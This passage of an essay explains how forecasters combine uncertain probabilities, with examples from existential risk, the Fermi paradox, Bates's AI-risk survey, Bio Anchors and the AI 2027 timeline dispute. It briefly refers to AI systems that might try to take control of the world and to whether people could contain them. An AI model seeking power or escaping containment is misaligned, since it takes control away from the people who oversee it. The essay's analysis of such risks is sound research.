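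Adding layers does little to reduce this kind of risk. Ten independent layers that each failed half the time would leave a risk of only 0.1%, but with the shared cause, no number of layers can bring the risk below 10%. Halving each of the four layers' chance of failing when the shared cause is absent lowers the risk from 13.5% to 10.2%. If the layers stay the same, halving the chance of the shared cause lowers the risk from 13.5% to 8.7%.

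A shared cause can also raise the chances of several dangers without making any of them certain. *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, calls such a condition an existential risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explains that a risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens humanity's ability to respond, even if it is not a catastrophe itself. If such a condition doubled each of the ten 2% dangers to 4%, the total risk would rise from 18.3% to 33.5%. The condition would still have a risk of zero in a list that counted only the chance of each item destroying humanity directly.

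### When more participants add risk

Adding laboratories can make a disaster more likely, just as adding researchers makes success more likely in Sandberg's cooks-and-broth model. Suppose ten laboratories could each release a dangerous technology, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With fifty laboratories, it is 92%.

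In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that when each member of a group acts on their own judgement, the group can act more often than it should, even if all its members want what is best for everyone else and usually judge well. This is because a harmful project goes ahead if just one of them overestimates its benefits enough.

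The title refers to the proposed remedy, that people defer to the group in such situations. If at least six of the ten laboratories had to agree, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 40% to about 3 in a million, provided that their errors were independent. If they all made the same errors, the chance would be 5% with or without the vote. Shared errors therefore reduce the risk when any one laboratory can cause the harm but increase it when a majority has to be wrong, so a forecaster has to know which rule applies before judging the effect of correlation.

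*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to deferring to the group, noting that Bostrom and his colleagues conceded that history does not clearly support it. The same arithmetic applies to beneficial acts that most people wrongly oppose. If each of ten scientists has a 5% chance of defying the consensus to publish a true and useful result, there is a 40% chance that at least one will publish it, whereas a strict majority rule would almost always suppress it. The case for deference is therefore stronger when a mistake would be irreversible than when others could correct it later.

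Competition can also raise the risk. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill in building the AI.

In a race of this kind, only the winner's precautions matter. If every team's AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the risk is 5% whether there are two teams or ten, compared with 40% when ten laboratories can each cause the disaster separately. The number of teams affects the risk by changing how they behave. If competition from eight more teams led everyone to accept a 15% risk, the total would triple. Multiplying each team's original probability would leave out this increase, because the probability depends on the number of teams.

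Carlsmith describes the same pressure in his fourth premise. He expects less responsible developers to use powerful systems despite the danger, and others to feel pressure to follow so they aren't left behind. If making AI safe costs money or reduces its abilities, careful developers are at a disadvantage unless they can coordinate. Stronger competition could therefore be a shared cause that makes several of his premises more likely.

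### Small harms that build up

The models so far treat a catastrophe as the result of one danger, a fixed chain of steps or the failure of every safeguard. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts such decisive catastrophes with accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, mass surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these harms would destroy humanity alone, but they make one another worse. Surveillance provokes resistance, for example, and governments respond with more surveillance.

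The rule for separate dangers overestimates the risk from this process because any one of the harms is survivable, while the rule for a chain of steps underestimates it because no fixed list of harms must all occur. Timing also matters, because a society that has recovered from one shock can better withstand the next. Sandberg's post makes a similar point about populations, which are more vulnerable to small disasters while still recovering from earlier ones.

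A simple model shows how much the interactions matter. Suppose that ten possible harms arise one after another, each with a 20% chance of occurring, and that society collapses if at least four occur. If one harm were enough, the chance of collapse would be 89%, and if all ten were necessary, it would be about one in 10 million. The table gives the chance that at least four harms occur when each one that occurs changes the probability of every later one.

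| Effect of each harm on the chance of later ones | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| Lowers it by 5 percentage points | 1.7% |
| No effect | 12% |
| Raises it by 10 percentage points | 40% |

The first row represents a society that learns from its mistakes. Carlsmith expects some of this, since a serious AI accident could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. Kasirzadeh's scenario is closer to the last row, where each harm damages the institutions that would have dealt with the next one. The scenario is a thought experiment, with no probabilities and with the critical thresholds left for other work. It shows how an accumulative catastrophe could happen, but not whether harms from AI will weaken institutions faster than people learn to repair them.

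A slow build-up of risk also creates a problem for regulators. According to Cappelen and colleagues, Vredenburgh argued that a rule against any development with a substantial chance of serious harm might never apply, because no single year's progress would raise the risk much. If the yearly risk of collapse starts at 0.01% and rises by only 0.01 percentage points each year, the chance that a collapse has happened after fifty years is about 12%.

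Cappelen and colleagues reply that an ideal version of the rule would consider the total risk, which must eventually cross any limit the regulator sets. It would also count how this year's development makes next year's harder to stop, as businesses and governments come to depend on AI. They accept that it may be difficult in practice to recognise when the risk crosses the limit. By then, the same dependence could have made a ban much more expensive than at the start.

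## Multiplying estimates that are themselves uncertain

Carlsmith multiplied single numbers, although nobody knows the right probability for any of his steps. A forecaster can instead give each factor a range of possible values. If the factors are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so multiplying guesses that are right on average gives an answer that is right on average. But that average can be far from the typical outcome, and some questions depend on the whole range.

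### A hundred expected civilisations and an empty galaxy

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates this with an invented example about alien life. Suppose the chance that a civilisation arises at any one star is the product of nine independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The average factor is 0.1, so the average product is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilisations on average. If the chance per star were known to be exactly one in a billion, the chance of an empty galaxy would be about e^(−100), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

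To include the uncertainty, they used Monte Carlo simulation. A computer drew a random value for every factor, calculated the result and repeated this many times. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the runs.

The mean is still 100 civilisations, but the median expected number is only about 9, and the expected number exceeds 100 in just 18% of cases. In about a quarter of cases it is below 1, which makes an empty galaxy quite likely. The high values can't offset these cases, because a galaxy with an expected number of 50 is already almost certain to contain at least one civilisation, and raising that number to 5,000 hardly changes the probability.

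The real calculation concerns the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between the huge number of places where intelligent life could arise and the absence of any sign of it. Astronomers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors:

- how many stars form each year
- the fraction of stars with planets
- the number of habitable planets around each of those stars
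- the fraction of habitable planets that develop life
- the fraction of those that develop intelligence
- the fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable
- how many years such civilisations last.

Sandberg and his colleagues replaced the usual single guesses with ranges in two ways. They first mixed published estimates at random, taking each factor from a different source, and then chose ranges based on their own reading of the science.

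| Source of the ranges | Mean number | Median number | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | 53 million | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| Their own judgement | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |

The paper concludes that there is no paradox, because an empty sky is unsurprising once we account for the uncertainty. Allowing for the failure to detect aliens so far raises the 52% to between 53% and 99.6%. The low figure is based on listening to a small sample of stars, and the high one on the absence of any sign that a civilisation has settled the galaxy.

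The empty sky mostly changes the estimate of the least certain factor. It lowers the median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but at most roughly halves the median estimate of how long civilisations last. Sandberg and colleagues therefore consider the empty sky very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

The main weakness is that the result depends heavily on one judgement, which is how uncertain we are about the rate at which life arises on a habitable planet. In the second calculation, this rate has a lognormal distribution with a median of one origin per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. A rate ten trillion times lower is only about a quarter of a standard deviation below the median. Even if every other factor takes its most optimistic published value, this uncertainty alone leaves a 41% chance that we are alone in the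 galaxy. Someone who thought chemistry justified a much narrower range would get a different answer.

The calculation also treats the factors as independent. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel showed that strong enough correlations could affect a related argument about where the improbable step lies. They tested two possible causes of correlation, gamma-ray bursts and life spreading between planets, and found only modest effects.

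Another objection is that the equation leaves out life that arises somewhere other than a planet. The number of factors also affects the result. A factor that is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 has a mean of 1, so multiplying by it leaves the mean result unchanged. But multiplying by ten such factors, five of each value, reduces the result to 0.6% of what it was. A forecaster who adds many uncertain factors can therefore make the typical result very small without having learned anything.

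### The same method applied to AI

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, applied the method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that advanced AI is invented and leaving out deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%.

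Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking a random respondent's answer for each step separately and multiplying the six answers. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and around 5% were at least 50%. The essay concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, and gives 1.6% as its headline estimate.

Many of the forecasts are low because a high estimate for one step can't make up for a low estimate for another. Six estimates of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 5% cuts the product to 0.4%, but changing it to 100% raises the product only to 7.8%.

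The claim about 3% holds by a narrow margin and only for the full survey. When Bates used only the self-described experts' answers, or adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers, just 35–40% of the artificial forecasts were below 3%.

The essay also assumes that a respondent's answers to different steps are unrelated, but someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the rest. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 20% chance and another gives each a 95% chance. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.006% and 73.5%, with a mean of 37%. If we instead pick one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the mean falls to 3.6%, because few of the mixed forecasts contain only high answers.

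Bates acknowledged that correlation was a serious weakness and later checked its effect by multiplying each respondent's own six answers together. This raised the headline figure from 1.6% to 2.3% and the simple mean from 9.6% to 17.3%, though missing answers may account for part of the difference. Bates did not think the change undermined the argument, given that the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. This is reasonable for the headline figure but less so for the simple mean, which nearly doubled.

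For many decisions, the simple mean matters more than the 1.6%, which is a geometric mean of odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). Suppose a traveller must cross one of two identical-looking bridges. One collapses in one crossing out of a thousand and the other in half of all crossings. If the traveller chooses at random, the chance of a collapse is 25%, the simple mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 3%, so an insurer who used it to set premiums would charge too little to cover the claims.

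If the artificial forecasts represent different worlds we might live in, as the essay suggests, the chance of catastrophe is their simple mean. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds for a different task, pooling several people's opinions on one question, where it can be a good way to estimate a single probability.

In the Fermi case, the question is whether the number of civilisations is zero. The answer depends on how often the expected number is very low, so uncertainty about the factors changes it. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe is an average, so if the factors are independent, widening their ranges without changing their means leaves it the same. If the survey had listed conditions for survival instead, as Soares does, the risk would have appeared to rise rather than fall.

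The spread of possible risks can still affect decisions. If the risk is probably tiny but might be very high, research that shows which is true could be worth more than another estimate of the average. Bates recommends studying whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take control, because answers to that question best separated low-risk forecasts from high-risk ones. However, a wide range of survey answers does not show whether respondents disagree about fixed facts or about things people could still change, such as how carefully companies will behave.

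### When nobody knows the hazard rate

Uncertainty about a yearly risk can greatly change the risk over a century. If a catastrophe is known to have a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Now suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is fixed but unknown, and equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%. Over a century, the lower rate gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe and the higher rate gives 85.3%, so the overall chance is 47%.

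The years are no longer independent for someone who doesn't know the rate, because each safe year makes the lower rate more likely. After fifty safe years, the probability of the higher rate has fallen from 50% to 29%, and the estimated chance of catastrophe in the following year from 1% to 0.62%. After a hundred safe years, that estimate is 0.35%, even if the actual risk has stayed the same.

The unknown rate is a shared cause that affects every year, and it lowers the risk of at least one bad year in the century, as with the laboratories that could each release a dangerous technology. If the rate is high, the century would probably contain several bad years, and those after the first don't add to that risk.

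The reverse calculation can go wrong in the same way. A forecaster who started with the 47% and treated the years as independent would get a yearly risk of 0.64%, which is about a third too low for the first year.

This model suits a continuing danger such as nuclear war better than a single transition to powerful AI, where the risk could rise sharply as the technology improves. A long safe record is also weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than about the risk of disasters that people survive, because nobody could look back on a record that ended in extinction.

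### How one growth rate made a forecast decades too late

Sometimes a forecast goes wrong mainly because of one factor. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report known as Bio Anchors, which became one of the most influential forecasts of advanced AI. She used five comparisons, including the computing capacity of the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person. She then estimated when developers would have that much computation, allowing for improvements in algorithms. The forecast centred on the 2050s.

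In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, the blogger Scott Alexander judges that date no longer plausible, although he praises most of the report's assumptions. Drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox, he finds that Cotra was close on how fast spending would grow and computation would get cheaper. But she expected better algorithms to make each unit of computation about 30% more effective every year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

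An error in a growth rate compounds. Over ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies effectiveness by 14, whereas tripling every year multiplies it by 59,000. Suppose an advanced AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as the best current model, and physical computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, the actual rate in Alexander's comparison. Developers would reach that level in 18 years if algorithms improved by 30% a year, Cotra's figure, and in 12 if their effectiveness tripled every year.

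Cotra relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation different programs needed to classify images as well as AlexNet, a program from 2012. The amount had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had grown about 68% a year. She lowered this figure because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities of an advanced AI. Later research found that progress was much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and by then AlexNet's task was easy.

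Undoing Cotra's adjustment would have closed less than half of the gap. In the example above, growth of 68% a year gives a wait of about 15 years. Cotra knew of only one other paper that had tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, and she said she had spent less time on this component than on any of the other three. Forecasters spend most of their time on the factors they find most interesting, which may not be the ones that affect the date most.

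Errors in other inputs could have contributed. *Open Thread 422*, a follow-up on the same blog, reports a reader's comment about Cotra's estimate that artificial systems would be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Cotra based this estimate partly on comparisons between other machines and their biological counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys. A tenfold error in it would matter much less than the error in algorithmic progress, because it would change the computation needed only once. With effective compute growing about elevenfold a year, the date would shift by about a year.

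### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent, came with a timelines forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic. One of the forecast's methods extrapolated the growth in AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given success rate (here 80%). The simulation drew most of its inputs from lognormal distributions. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal examined the code and found that it included no uncertainty for one of the most influential inputs.

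The forecasters assigned a probability of roughly 40% to faster-than-exponential growth. In that case, the first doubling of the time horizon took about 4.5 months, and in every run each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times therefore add up to at most 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, however many doublings are needed, and the time horizon becomes infinite at that point.

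The table shows how much the 10% matters. A time horizon that starts at 15 minutes must double 16 times to reach about eight years of full-time work, while one that starts at 15 nanoseconds must double 52 times.

| Reduction in each doubling time | Months for 16 doublings | Months for 52 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 234 |
| 5% | 50 | 84 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |

With a 10% reduction, starting from almost no ability delays the result by only eight months. According to titotal, a Reddit user changed the starting point to 15 nanoseconds in the actual simulation, which still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035. Such dates for an AI that can barely do anything depend mostly on the model's assumed curve.

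The forecasters expected acceleration because people may need fewer new skills to move from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks, and because recent progress had been faster than the long-run trend. titotal replied that these arguments did not support this particular curve, since many others also grow faster than an exponential. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the criticism but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

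Another critic objected to using lognormal distributions for doubling times, because they can give a lot of probability to extremely fast growth. The forecast's other method used two such distributions, one for current progress and one for progress after AI had mastered RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

| Doubling time | 80% range | Median | Mean | Chance of less than one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
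| Current progress | 2.5 to 9 months | 4.7 months | 5.4 months | 0.1% |
| After mastering RE-Bench | 0.5 to 18 months | 3 months | 8 months | 22% |

In the second distribution, the median doubling time is shorter than before but the mean is longer, and doubling times of less than a month become fairly likely. If six doublings remain and all take the same time, the median total is 18 months and the mean is 48, but there is a 10% chance that the total is three months or less.

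The critic suggested a different skewed curve, the inverse Gaussian. Lifland replied that it looked very similar for current progress. Even for the second distribution, an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance has almost the same 80% range, 0.44 to 18.7 months. The very fast forecasts therefore come mainly from the width of the range, and changing the type of curve would not remove them.

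Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms, dropped one argument for acceleration, and in June 2025 released an updated model that treated the 10% as uncertain. The AI Futures Project later replaced the model. Zvi's *AI #163* notes that the group shortened its forecasts again in April 2026.

The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) shortened them further. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

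METR reported in the same month that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. By then, steady exponential growth would still have given a doubling time of 4.5 months, and the original 10% rule would have given about 2.6 months. METR's figure lies between the two, although it covers a longer period and uses a 50% success rate. Progress has been faster than the steady version of the model assumed, but this does not show that the curve titotal criticised was right.

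### Checking a combined forecast

A forecaster can find the most important inputs by changing them one at a time. *The practical value of flawed models*, for example, describes an experiment that set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero in the AI 2027 code. The next table shows the effect of changing each input separately in the earlier example, in which AI needs a trillion times more effective compute.

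| Change | Years until AI has enough effective compute |
|---|---|
| None (computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, algorithms improve 3-fold) | 12 |
| AI needs ten times less compute | 11 |
| AI needs ten times more compute | 13 |
| Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | 18 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 8 |

The rate of algorithmic progress deserves more research here than the exact amount of compute needed. The range tested for each input should reflect its uncertainty, because varying every input by the same 10% would hide the difference between a well-measured input and a guess.

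Inputs that share a cause should also be changed together. A fall in investment could slow the growth of computing power and also slow algorithmic progress, because some innovations depend on scale. In the example, reducing the growth of computing power to 2-fold a year extends the wait from 12 years to 15, and so does reducing algorithmic progress to 1.7-fold a year. If both happen, the wait is 23 years. A forecaster who tested only one change at a time would miss the combined case, and a simulation that drew the two rates independently would give it too low a probability.

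Another check is to ask people for the final estimate directly, preferably before anyone has seen the result of the calculation. Bates's survey asked respondents for their overall estimate of the risk, and the average answer was 23.2%. This is close to the 18.7% from multiplying the average answers to the six steps and the 17.3% mean from multiplying each person's own answers, but about 14 times the headline figure of 1.6%.

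A direct estimate can also be wrong, and people may adjust their answers to make them consistent. But a forecaster who finds such a large gap should look for its cause before trusting either number. Here, most of the gap comes from mixing different people's answers and reporting a geometric mean, since the respondents' own answers to the six steps imply a risk much closer to their direct estimates.
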